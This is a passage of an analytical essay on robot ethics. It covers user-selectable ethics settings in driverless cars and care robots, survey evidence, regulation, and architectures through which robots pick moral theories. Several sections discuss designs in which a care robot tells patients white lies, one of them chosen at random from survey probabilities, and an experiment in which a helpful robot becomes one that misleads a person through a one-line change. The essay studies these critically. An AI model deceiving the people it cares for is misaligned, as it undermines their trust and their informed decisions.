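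Anyone can read this rule, which makes it easier to discuss than a weight of 0.6, but its effects are less obvious than its wording. The robot would open the curtains for an undressed woman who screams, but not for one who calmly insists. The group might decide that this is fine, but it has to notice it first. It also needs to know how reliably the robot detects distress, and what the building is like. Another rule has the robot close the curtains while dressing someone unless they are on the third floor or above, but people in a taller building opposite could still see in.

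Townsend and colleagues don't expect everyone to agree. They hope that discussion will at least show where people disagree, and they want the group to draw up a policy for disagreements it can't resolve. They call the work a proof of concept that sets aside many questions of feasibility. They present the dressing rules as an illustration and did not test whether groups of stakeholders write good ones.

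If Mr. Smith joined such a group, it would ask him what a robot may say to people who refuse to exercise. The first rule might be that the robot encourages them, or asks what is wrong if they have already refused twice that day. Somebody might then propose letting the robot invent a story if honest encouragement has failed for a month and a doctor thinks the danger is serious. Mr. Smith could argue against this, but he would be only one of many members. If he got his robot two years later, nobody would have asked him about its rules.

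However, a rule can return part of the choice to the individual. One of Townsend and colleagues' rules has the robot choose clothes that suit the user's culture "unless the user advises otherwise". An equivalent rule for Mr. Smith would have the robot tell him the truth unless he had agreed beforehand to the occasional white lie. He could decide whether to agree without knowing any moral theory. But if he agreed, he might not believe the robot when it told him it was going to the junkyard.

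## Should users be allowed to choose?

Supporters of user choice argue that it respects the user's autonomy, treats moral disagreement fairly, and leaves a person responsible for what the robot does. Each argument is much stronger when the robot's decisions affect only the person who chose its principles.

### The case for letting users choose

Competent adults have the right to make bad decisions about their own lives. The Ethics Commission, in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report for the German transport ministry, applied this idea to care robots as well as cars. A robot may lay out a patient's medicine, but the patient must keep the right to decide whether to take it. By the same reasoning, Mr. Smith may refuse to exercise and may decide whether his robot can trick him into exercising. If he agreed in advance to white lies, the robot is following his decision when it tells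 one. If his daughter or the care company agreed for him, his autonomy is a reason against allowing the lies, at least while he can decide for himself.

Autonomy doesn't give anyone the right to decide what risks other people face, though. The commission wanted the law to balance freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others. A driver who sets his car to protect him above all else is also deciding what happens to pedestrians. Care robots can raise the same problem. If Mr. Smith told his robot to hide missed exercise sessions from his nurse, she might adjust his medicine based on false information.

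The argument from disagreement has a similar limit. If patients choose for themselves, no manufacturer imposes its view of lying on them, and Mr. Smith and his neighbour can each choose a different answer. But a car's owner and a pedestrian can't each have their own answer in a crash. The car follows the owner's theory, which the pedestrian may reject. If parliament had made the rule, she would at least have had a vote.

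Someone who chose a robot's principles can be asked to justify them. If Mr. Smith allowed white lies and later feels foolish, he can blame himself. Having somebody responsible matters more when a car kills a pedestrian, but blaming the driver is fair only if he understood what he was choosing. Passengers using the ethical knob may not understand their choice, because they often can't tell from the knob's position who will be safer.

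### Mandatory settings as a way out of a prisoner's dilemma

In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the state should impose the same ethics setting on every driverless car. According to Bracanović's summary in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they reason that even people who would sacrifice themselves to save a greater number will choose selfish settings once they notice that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. More people will then die than if nobody had a choice.

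This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but if everyone is selfish, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, Johanna and another driver can each choose a cooperative setting, which minimizes deaths, or a selfish one, which protects the car's own passengers. The risks below are made-up figures, in deaths per million trips.

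| Johanna's setting | Other driver's setting | Johanna's risk | Other driver's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selfish | Cooperative | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cooperative | Selfish | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The selfish setting lowers Johanna's risk from 1 to 0.5 if the other driver chooses the cooperative setting, and from 3 to 2 if the other driver chooses the selfish one, so she chooses the selfish setting either way. The other driver reasons the same way, and both end up with a risk of 2. Neither can improve this alone, because a driver who switches to the cooperative setting first faces a risk of 3. Making the cooperative setting mandatory lowers the risk for both from 2 to 1.

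*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the argument, gives Gogoll and Müller's own example, with three people and two cars. Selfish settings lead to 1.5 expected deaths and the mandatory setting to 1. These figures fit a crash that must kill everyone in one of the cars, when one car carries two people and the other carries one. On average, 1.5 people die if chance decides which car, and one person dies if the cars minimize deaths. For someone equally likely to be any of the three people, the risk of death falls from a half to a third.

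The mandatory setting would leave someone who always drives alone worse off. In this crash it always sacrifices him, so his risk rises from a half to certainty. He might still accept the mandate for other people's sake, or because he sometimes walks in a group, but Gogoll and Müller wanted to show that the mandate was in everyone's interest.

The game also assumes that drivers care only about themselves. Suppose Johanna gives the other driver's risk half the weight of her own. If the other driver is cooperative, she now prefers to cooperate, because her weighted total is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if she cooperates and 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 if she protects herself. If the other driver is selfish, she still prefers to protect herself, because her total is then 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, compared with 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 if she cooperates. Drivers like her would cooperate if they could trust each other to cooperate.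 A mandate would give them that trust, but so might a cooperative default that few people changed.

Pedestrians aren't in the table, but they are a better reason to restrict drivers' choices. They have no setting of their own, so a selfish driver can put them at risk without facing any extra risk in return.

The argument is weak when applied to Mr. Smith's choice about white lies. Letting his robot tell them at home doesn't make his neighbour's robot less honest, so there is no collective problem for a mandate to solve. A collective problem would arise if the two men shared a robot and each could tell it to answer his own calls first.

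### Surveys about driverless cars

A mandate can only save lives if people buy the cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, investigated this with six online surveys of people in the United States:

| Participants | Result |
|---|---|
| 182 | 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 451 | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
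| 259 | People imagined riding with a relative or colleague; with a relative, the median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a protective car and 19 for one that minimized deaths |
| 267 | A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points out of 100 for morality, 50 as a car for others, and 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | Average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario |
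| 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 with it |

The first four surveys suggest that people face something like Johanna's dilemma, because they want others to have cooperative cars but prefer protective ones for themselves. The last two suggest that a mandate would be unpopular. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore think regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive. Driverless cars might eliminate up to 90% of accidents, so a rule that led people to delay buying them could cause more deaths than it prevented.

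The participants were online workers who were paid 25 cents each, and they judged crashes whose outcomes were certain. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that these opinions about a very new issue might not last.

Later studies agree only in part. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Asked to choose a setting for their own car, only 23% of the British participants and 16% of the Japanese chose to protect the occupants. The most popular choice in the UK was to save the most people (46%), and in Japan it was to save pedestrians (57%). These results are a problem for Bracanović, who assumes that personal settings would be mostly selfish, and for the prisoner's dilemma argument.

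But the answers changed when people thought about their families. When participants imagined a young relative who often rode in the car, support for protecting the occupants rose to 57% in the UK and 40% in Japan. When the relative was often a pedestrian, support for saving pedestrians rose to 50% in the UK and 74% in Japan. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) likewise found in seven studies that people's decisions depended on their perspective and on how they made the decision. A car dealer could probably influence a customer's ethics setting by asking about her children. Such shifts weaken the argument from autonomy, but they also make surveys a poor basis for a mandate.

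Takaguchi and colleagues review a survey of 580 people in China, who were willing to pay more for a car that protected its occupants. In another study they cite, about 40% of participants chose to treat two groups of people equally instead of saving the larger one when given that option. Earlier surveys that made participants choose one group may have overstated support for minimizing deaths.

People in the UK and Japan were less willing to buy a driverless car if every car had the same setting. In the UK, 74% said they were likely to buy one when the question mentioned no setting, but only 47% if all cars protected their occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% if all cars protected pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that cars would sell best with personal settings.

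That comparison is slightly biased against mandates, because respondents answered the baseline question before learning how each setting would decide who dies. A better estimate is the share of people who would buy a car under at least one of the three settings, which was about 77% in the UK sample and 79% in the Japanese one. Choice therefore still seems to increase sales. Suppose that driverless cars would prevent 90% of deaths if everyone bought them, and that this benefit is proportional to the share of people who buy them. Sales to 47% of people would then prevent about 42% of deaths, and sales to 77% would prevent about 69%. Selfish settings would have to cause a great many deaths to cancel out that difference.

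If these figures are even roughly right, the case for a strict mandate is weak while most people still drive their own cars. It gets stronger once nearly everyone has a driverless car, because there are few sales left to lose. But none of the surveys measured actual purchases.

### Changing one line of code

A robot that lets people change its principles might also let them make it harmful. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how small the change can be. They set up a simple version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two small humanoid robots moved around an arena with two buttons, only one of them correct. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was correct, and the other acted as her assistant and knew the answer.

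About once a second, the assistant considered five options: going to the left or right button, pointing to the left or right button, or doing nothing. For each option it predicted where both robots would end up, then calculated how good that outcome was for the human (h) and for itself (r). It acted on the option with the highest value, provided that this was clearly better than the worst one. The definition of "value" determined its character:

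- The ethical robot maximized h. If the human headed for the wrong button, the robot pointed out the right one.
- The competitive robot maximized r. It went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did.
- The aggressive robot maximized −h. If the human headed for the correct button, the robot pointed her to the wrong one. If she was already making a mistake, it did nothing.

The three versions differed by only one line of code. Everything the ethical robot used to help her, including its prediction that she would follow its advice, also helped the aggressive robot harm her. Similarly, if Mr. Smith's robot can predict that the junkyard story will get him to exercise, it can probably also predict which story would get him to sign a cheque.

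The experiment was very simple. The "human" was a robot programmed to obey the assistant's pointing, whereas a real person would presumably stop trusting Mr. Smith's robot after a few bad tips. Vanderelst and Winfield also worried mainly about unscrupulous manufacturers and hackers, not ordinary users. No one can easily select −h if the menu doesn't offer it, and a robot with fixed principles has a vulnerable line of code too. So the result is a reason to keep users away from the code, but not necessarily from every setting.

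Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, so they called for legislation.

### Who takes the blame?

A manufacturer might welcome an ethics setting because it could then blame the customer for any deaths. In *Here's a terrible idea*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2014) objects that this only shifts the problem to customers, who he thinks are the wrong people to hold responsible. He adds that an injury caused by a user's setting "may be premeditated if it's foreseen". Someone who chose months earlier to put pedestrians second doesn't have the excuse of a driver who swerves in a panic.

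Lin is right that choosing in advance removes the excuse of panic. But foreseeing a death differs from intending it, and defenders of double effect put great weight on the difference. Drivers already make choices that affect who gets hurt. Someone who buys a heavy car to protect her family can foresee that it may injure a pedestrian more badly, but few people would call the injury premeditated. A setting that made the car aim at pedestrians of a particular age would be harder to defend.

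The ethicist Jason Millar replied to Lin, and Hot Air's *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014) reprints part of his argument. Millar suggests that where a decision involves deep moral commitments, the law could treat a manufacturer's failure to get the user's informed consent as a kind of product defect. The manufacturer would still have to explain the setting, much as a doctor has to explain an operation. He concedes that ethics settings could lead to complicated new lawsuits, as consent requirements have in healthcare.

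Informed consent works best when the person consenting is the one at risk. Mr. Smith can consent to white lies about his own health, but a driver can't consent on behalf of a pedestrian. Millar's proposal could therefore settle whether the manufacturer treated the driver properly while leaving open whether either of them treated the pedestrian properly.

It is probably fairest to divide the blame according to what each party could control and foresee. The user should answer for choosing a selfish setting, and the manufacturer for offering it, for explaining it badly, or for a car that doesn't follow it. The Ethics Commission said automation moves accountability from the driver towards manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that make policy and legal decisions. A selfish setting would move some of it back to the driver. In Mr. Smith's home, the person who allowed the junkyard story should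 answer for it. If that was his daughter, she is still to blame even though the robot told the lie.

### What official rules allow

The Ethics Commission's rules are advice, not law, but they would rule out several possible settings:

- A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- It must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
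- It must not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The last rule matters most for user choice because it seems to forbid a setting that kills a pedestrian to save a passenger. The commission also refused to impose a duty on passengers to give up their lives for others. It objected to imposing the sacrifice, so a passenger could perhaps still volunteer.

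The commission didn't clearly support a mandate like Gogoll and Müller's either. It warned that a state that prescribed the "correct" ethical decision could become very paternalistic. It accepted that programming cars to minimize victims might be justified if this reduced everyone's risk equally before anyone knew who the victims would be, and it compared this to compulsory vaccination. But it denied that a car may therefore sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several lives are already in danger and the car can save only some.

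Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, requires accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics. It leaves much else open, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes its treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". A 2022 EU regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles is stricter about selfishness, and forbids subordinating the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of the people inside. The ethical knob's egoistic setting would be very hard to reconcile with that rule.

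These rules apply to vehicles, so a care company can't use them to decide whether Mr. Smith may accept or refuse white lies. The commission's remarks about medicine suggest only that his robot shouldn't force him to exercise.

### A limited menu above a moral minimum

A compromise is to set a minimum that no user can change and offer a few choices above it. In a car, the minimum could forbid settings that favour passengers over pedestrians, but still let passengers accept more risk to spare others. In Johanna's game, this minimum removes the selfish setting, so it solves the dilemma as well as a full mandate would. But it would also lose some of the customers who insist on protecting their families.

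A minimum standard for Mr. Smith's robot might require it to call for help in an emergency, report truthfully to his nurse, and never use force or tell him a frightening lie, such as the junkyard story. He could then decide how often it reminds him, how closely it monitors him, and whether it may tell white lies.

A utilitarian could object that the last restriction denies Mr. Smith a lie that would do him good and that he might have been happy to allow. He could consent to stories in general, even if the robot couldn't ask him about this one. A strict Kantian could object that the menu still includes white lies. A minimum can still reduce moral disagreement, though not eliminate it, because people with different theories may accept the same short list of prohibitions for different reasons.

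What users may choose could also depend on the robot's task. R Street's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* defends moral diversity among general-purpose AI systems within the limits of the law. It also proposes that systems doing dangerous specialist work, such as surgery, follow a professional code. A care robot would need both approaches. It could follow Mr. Smith's taste when talking about his football team and the rules for nurses when handling his medicine. The junkyard story is harder to classify because it is conversation that works as a treatment, so applying the stricter code seems safer.

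Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and wants cars with no rules for choosing between lives. He argues that personal settings let passengers use others merely as means, and that mandatory settings let the state do the same. He also argues on utilitarian grounds that people might come to fear cars that could sacrifice them, just as they would fear hospitals that killed one healthy patient to give organs to five others.

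However, even without such rules, a car's behavior in a crash affects who gets hurt, and its designers can often predict who that will be. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars should brake by default instead of swerving, which comes close to what Bracanović wants. But Hölzer points out that a system with fewer crashes can still shift harm from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists. A braking rule may well be the best minimum, since it is simple and doesn't require the car to count victims, but choosing it is still a moral decision that someone has to defend.

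It is not obvious who should make that choice. Lin would let industry try to write the standards first and have regulators step in if it failed. Manufacturers know what their cars can do, but they also want to sell them, and the surveys suggest that many families would like cars that protect their occupants. A popular vote would give pedestrians a say, though Bracanović objects that a majority can be wrong about ethics. Hölzer discusses a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair that combines public opinion with moral theory and human rights. He adds that engineers have to be involved to ensure that a car can do what the standards require.

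Cars may put anyone on the street at risk, so it makes most sense for parliament to set the minimum for them and for an independent body to review how manufacturers apply it. The Ethics Commission recommended a review of this kind. For care robots, professional bodies could draft the minimum together with patients, as in Townsend and colleagues' stakeholder groups. A care company shouldn't be able to lower the minimum for its own convenience. Mr. Smith should make the choices above that minimum while he is able to.

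## How can a robot choose the principle itself?

The choices Mr. Smith makes when his robot arrives can't cover everything that happens later, and nobody can ask him in the moment whether he wants to be deceived. Some researchers therefore want the robot to choose the principle itself while it is running. The published proposals base the rule for this choice on the information the robot has, the kind of situation it is in, or how people have judged similar cases.

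### Choosing by available information

In *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, Song and Yeung start from an observation by the economist Amartya Sen, that moral rules differ in the information they use. Applied to a care robot, the differences look roughly like this:

| Rule | What the robot needs to know |
|---|---|
| Maximizing utilitarianism | The probability of every outcome, and how good or bad it is for everyone affected, on a single scale |
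| Satisficing utilitarianism, which accepts any option that is good enough | Whether the expected outcomes of each option reach a set threshold |
| Maximin | How the worst outcomes of the options rank |
| A ban on lying | Whether the statement it is about to make is false |

Song and Yeung's selection rule activates a moral rule in a given context if and only if all the information the moral rule needs is available, or is easy to obtain and calculate. A learning system estimates the values, and a conventional program then applies whichever moral rule is active.

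Several moral rules can be active at once. Song and Yeung's example is the footbridge case, with a machine that can rank the outcomes but has no complete probabilities or exact utilities. It also knows the relevant prohibitions. Two moral rules become active:

- A deontological rule treats doing harm as worse than allowing it, so the machine must not push the man.
- Under maximin, the machine must not push him either. If it does nothing, five people die and the man lives, but if it pushes him and he fails to stop the trolley, all six die.

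The verdicts agree, and Song and Yeung conclude that having several active rules need not cause a conflict. But the agreement depends on the chance that the man fails to stop the trolley. In the usual version of the case, he is certain to stop it, so the worst result of pushing him is one death. Maximin then supports the push, and the two active rules give opposite verdicts.

Song and Yeung admit that such conflicts can happen. In trolley dilemmas, utilitarian and deontological rules often disagree, and the selection rule doesn't settle which one to follow. They expect this to be rare in practice, because a real machine would have to use factors such as the weather and its surroundings to estimate its chance of saving the five people, so the utilitarian rule would seldom become active. They respond similarly to the case of an autonomous weapon that could sacrifice a small group of civilians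 to save a large group of soldiers. They agree that this would be wrong and that their design can't exclude it, but they think the calculation would usually be too complex.

Relying on that is odd, because their design includes a learning system built solely to make such calculations easier. As engineers improve it, the weapon will more often be able to make the calculations that sacrificing the civilians requires.

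### Would a better sensor change the robot's morality?

Suppose Mr. Smith's robot can rank outcomes but has no probabilities for them. At worst, he believes the junkyard story and still doesn't exercise, which is worse than the worst result of honesty, that he just doesn't exercise. Maximin and the ban on lying both favour honesty, so the robot tells him the truth.

The care company then adds a fitness sensor and his medical records. From these the robot estimates that the story has an 80% chance of working and an honest reminder a 20% chance. With the utilities from the HERA model, the two options come out as follows:

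- lying: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 2
- honesty: 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3

The utilitarian rule is now active, and it favours the lie.

New facts can change what someone should do without changing the standards they judge by. For example, a doctor may treat a patient differently after reading his records. The sensor, however, has changed the robot's standards.

The sensor also creates a new conflict, because the robot still knows that the story is false, which keeps the ban on lying active. Under Song and Yeung's rule, more information can activate moral rules but never deactivate them, so a better-informed robot is likely to face more conflicts. If the robot lacks some of the information that each moral rule needs, no moral rule is active, and the builder has to add a fallback.

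There is some case for treating ease of calculation as a moral reason. A moral rule that nobody can apply gives no guidance, and many utilitarians recommend rules of thumb for decisions that don't merit long calculation. And if several theories are equally justified, as Song and Yeung hold, convenience seems a harmless way to choose among them.

However, how much effort a decision deserves depends on what is at stake. A nurse can reasonably guess which biscuits Mr. Smith would like, but she shouldn't guess his dose of blood thinner just to avoid looking it up. Song and Yeung's rule doesn't account for the stakes, so a moral rule that is hard to apply stays inactive even when someone's life depends on the answer. Someone also has to define "easy". A robot allowed to calculate for an hour could end up with different ethics from one allowed only a second.

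### Attaching conditions to the robot's values

Dennis and colleagues address the more modest problem that values suited to one situation can be wrong in another. They start with a default ethical encoding, meaning the utilities, goals and other values that the system reasons with. Each context is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where the guard φ is a logical condition, such as "it is night and people are awake", and f is a change to the encoding. The program makes the change when φ is true.

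One example is a smart home that saves electricity. Having the lights off has a utility of 1. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and in the evening, and 0 at night. Every ten minutes the home checks whether a light is on, and switches it off if the total utility of doing so is above 0.

| Context | Effect of switching the light off | Total | What the home does |
|---|---|---|---|
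| Day | People can still see | 1 | Switches it off |
| Evening | People can't see, and need to | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leaves it on |
| Night | People can't see, but don't need to | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switches it off |

Juno, the full system, repeats a cycle. It collects information from its surroundings, infers which contexts apply, restores the default values, and makes every change whose guard is true. HERA then works out which actions are permissible. Juno performs one of them, or does nothing if there are none.

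Someone installs the ethical theory beforehand, so it stays the same throughout. In Dennis and colleagues' case study, noisy children are disturbing a parent, and the home can quieten them by switching on a games console. A utilitarian home does this whether the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents or watch television. A Kantian home does it only for the presents, because they benefit the children. Switching on the console so that the parent can watch television would use the children merely as a means.

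The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions, so on a quiet evening it is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions the Kantian reasoner doesn't veto. The home then uses both theories, but applies them in the same order in every context.

ETHAN, the earlier agent with ranked principles, comes closer to selecting principles by context. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes how it dealt with exceptional circumstances in unmanned aircraft. A planning system proposed plans and labelled each with the principles it affected, for instance because the plan involved a collision or broke the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then ordered the plans using an ethical policy for that context. But Dennis and colleagues point out that the ranking has to come from outside the system,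 and that ETHAN's designers did not explain how it would be supplied.

A builder could extend the guards so that they select whole theories. Mr. Smith's robot might use double effect when talking about his health and utilitarianism when playing games with him. If the robot considers telling him between hands of poker that it is going to the junkyard, both guards are true. Dennis and colleagues already check that overlapping contexts don't conflict about values. The same check on theories would expose this conflict before the robot reached Mr. Smith's home. The builder would still have to resolve it, perhaps by limiting utilitarianism to statements about the cards.

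### Checking every context

Someone who changes a guard needs to know whether the system still does what matters most. For the smart home, Dennis and colleagues wrote one such requirement as a formula:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B stands for what the system believes and D for what it tries to do. So whenever the home believes there is a fire, it must eventually try to evacuate the people inside. A model checker checked every possible combination and sequence of contexts and proved that both the utilitarian and the Kantian home meet this requirement. If a system fails a requirement, the checker produces a counterexample, a specific series of events in which the system violates it.

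This would suit a robot whose user can change its settings as long as they meet a fixed minimum. Dennis and colleagues expect people to change their minds about matters such as children's screen time, but legal and social limits apply whatever the user prefers. Mr. Smith could relax his robot's rules on white lies, but the checker would reject any change that allowed the robot to mislead his nurse.

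The fire proof shows only that the home will try to evacuate people if it believes there is a fire. It doesn't cover a fire that a broken smoke detector misses, and it doesn't show that the evacuation will succeed. It also doesn't carry over to other theories, since the smart home that left people inside during a fire was using double effect. A builder whose robot switches theories would have to check every requirement under each theory.

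In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher use an example to show that asking stakeholders for their values doesn't guarantee that a system is correct. The home that left people inside illustrates this because each of its values looked sensible on its own.

### Choosing by similar cases

According to the abstract of *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* (2019), without an agreed moral theory, it seems difficult or impossible to build a morally competent robot. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, a team at Georgia Tech and Penn State, began with how people decide. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019), they proposed a robot that gets recommendations based on utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's duties. A component called the arbiter would pick among them, influenced by the situation and by moral emotions such as guilt, shame and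 empathy.

They planned to give the robot a store of cases rather than program the theories directly. Each case would record the features of a situation and what a framework recommends in it. In a new situation, the robot would look for a similar case, much as a lawyer looks for a precedent.

To fill the store of cases, Chen, Arkin and colleagues asked people about two situations. In one, someone teaching an older adult to sort pills could offer false encouragement. In the other, someone playing a board game with a child could lose on purpose or let the child cheat. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* reports that the team collected 100 responses from ordinary adults in January 2020 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In February they invited 30 ethics experts and received 22 valid responses.

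The ordinary adults gave their own opinions. The experts worked out what someone would decide under each of five frameworks: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, which centres on people's needs within their relationships. So the expert data show how philosophers apply these theories, not which theory they believe.

In pill sorting, ordinary adults were cautious about deception when the learner was performing badly. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen and colleagues report the same caution under utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Their list does not include social justice theory. A robot choosing among those four theories would therefore act much the same whichever it picked, at least with someone who keeps making dangerous mistakes. Its selection rule would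 matter more with a person who is doing fairly well and just needs cheering up.

A second survey of ordinary adults added an adult board-game player and a child learning to swim. Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *From HHI to HRI*, explain that these additions help separate the effect of a person's age from the effect of the task's risk. Age could matter because adults have a stronger claim to autonomy than children, which would make deceiving Mr. Smith worse than letting a six-year-old win at draughts.

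### What the surveys can tell a robot

All these questions were about people deceiving people. Someone might let a grandson flatter his grandmother about her pill sorting but object to a machine doing it. Borenstein and colleagues call it largely an open question whether the answers carry over to robots. The team has since studied robots directly in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues), which examines how people judge whether a robot should deceive. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier questionnaire in which most participants accepted robot deception that benefited them, although it lowered their trust in robots. The questionnaire covered only low-risk groups, so it is weak evidence about a frail man who depends on his robot every day.

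It is also unclear whose answers the robot should follow. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* points out that many drivers break the speed limit, but this doesn't make speeding right. Following experts is not clearly better. The team counted philosophy professors who teach ethics as experts, but such professors disagree profoundly with one another and may know little about robots.

*A Robot Ethics Dilemma* proposes looking for overlap, on the grounds that an act both groups endorse is more likely to be appropriate. Where there is no consensus, the robot could do something that at least some people would find reasonable, preferably when little is at stake. This works for the board game but doesn't help with the junkyard story, because some people would find the lie reasonable and others the truth, and Mr. Smith's health is at stake either way.

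### How the robot finds its case

For pill sorting, Chen and colleagues designed a version of the system for the Nao robot. It works as follows:

1. Someone selects a framework in advance, or the opinions of ordinary adults.
2. The robot describes the situation by two features: whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor, and whether the person is calm or frustrated.
3. It finds the stored case with the most similar features.
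4. That case contains a probability for each action, taken from the survey answers. The robot picks honesty or deception at random according to these probabilities.
5. It picks a matching gesture, again at random.

In the paper's example, a robot using utilitarian cases is working with a user who is calm and performing acceptably but has just made a mistake. The robot randomly selects deception, so it makes a happy movement as though the pills were in the right place.

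The similarity step can use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. Two yes-or-no features give four possible situations, so a complete store always contains an exact match. Distance matters if the features come in degrees, an extension that Chen and colleagues suggest. Suppose calm is 0 and frustrated is 1, and the robot rates a struggling user's frustration at 0.4. The stored case of a calm, struggling user is 0.4 away and the case of a frustrated, struggling user is 0.6 away, so the robot follows the calm case. If the user sighs and the rating rises to 0.6, the robot follows the frustrated case.

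Unless the designer weights the features, this measure treats equal changes in mood and performance as equally important. That seems wrong for medicine, where filling a pillbox incorrectly is more dangerous than being in a bad mood.

The random choice in step 4 is harder to defend. If 60% of the relevant answers favoured false encouragement, the robot would deceive people in that situation six times out of ten. Chen and colleagues use randomness to stop the robot becoming repetitive, which is a good reason to vary its gestures but not whether it tells the truth. The robot could tell Mr. Smith the junkyard story on Monday and the truth on Tuesday, even though nothing relevant had changed. Following the majority answer would avoid this inconsistency.

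Step 1 also means that this robot doesn't choose its own theory. The arbiter in the 2019 proposal was supposed to choose between frameworks, but here it only chooses between cases within one framework. According to *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, a robot "may one day" use features of an interaction to determine which framework to apply.

Chen and colleagues were still implementing the design when they described it. They planned to try it on physical robots, for both pill sorting and the child's game, and to find out whether people considered the robots' behaviour acceptable. In a later abstract, *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT*, Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues mention scenarios with the software and humanoid robots but give no results from them.

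### Adding empathy

Moral emotions were meant to provide the missing choice between frameworks. Arkin and colleagues adapt a psychological model of guilt by Smits and De Boeck, and calculate the empathy that robot *i* should have in situation *j* like this:

Empathy(*i*, *j*) = *a*<sub>*j*</sub> × (β<sub>*j*</sub> − θ<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here β<sub>*j*</sub> is how strongly the situation evokes empathy, θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the robot's threshold, and *a*<sub>*j*</sub> measures, from 0 to 1, how necessary an empathic response is. Suppose Mr. Smith says that he is too old for all this. If β is 6, θ is 2 and *a* is 0.5, the robot's empathy is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. With a threshold of 5, the robot's empathy would be 0.5.

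The formula doesn't yet give the robot a theory. Arkin and colleagues intend the result to bias it towards one ethical action or another, but they don't specify which framework an empathy value of 2 should favour. Empathy might lead a carer to comfort Mr. Smith with a white lie, or to feel that a discouraged man deserves the truth more than anyone. The designer would have to choose between these, and people with different moral theories would disagree about the choice.

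It is also unclear whose emotions count. Arkin and colleagues refer sometimes to the robot's simulated emotions and sometimes to those of the people around it. They want to protect people's dignity and reduce their guilt, shame and frustration. But if Mr. Smith's frustration made the robot more willing to deceive him, its lies would tend to come when he was least able to question them.

The argument for giving robots moral emotions is that these emotions guide human judgement. But the psychologists Arkin and colleagues quote say that feelings can both strengthen and weaken moral judgements, and that the exact link is debated. The guilt in Arkin's earlier work is less worrying, because it could only tighten a military robot's constraints. Empathy in a care robot could loosen a constraint against lying, so it would be prudent to let empathy affect the robot's tone and timing but not its honesty.

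### Predictability, explanation and stakes

Context guards make a robot the most predictable, because a builder can list the contexts in advance and check them all. Under Song and Yeung's rule, Mr. Smith can't see which information the robot has, so he may not be able to tell when its ethics have changed. With a case store, the random choice makes individual decisions unpredictable even to the designer.

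All these robots could explain themselves to some extent. Song and Yeung stress that people could trace afterwards which moral rule was active and which values it used, but not how the learning system had arrived at those values. They think this is acceptable in exchange for better estimates. But a robot that said "I lied because I had enough data to be a utilitarian" would explain its decision without justifying it. A robot with guards could give an actual reason, such as that it was night and nobody needed to see. A robot with a case store could cite the most similar case and tell Mr. Smith how people had answered it, but not why they answered that way.

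The case store does account for stakes better. People who answer questions about pills and board games presumably consider what could go wrong, so their answers reflect the danger. Guards account for stakes only where somebody has written a condition such as "fire", and Song and Yeung's rule doesn't account for them at all.

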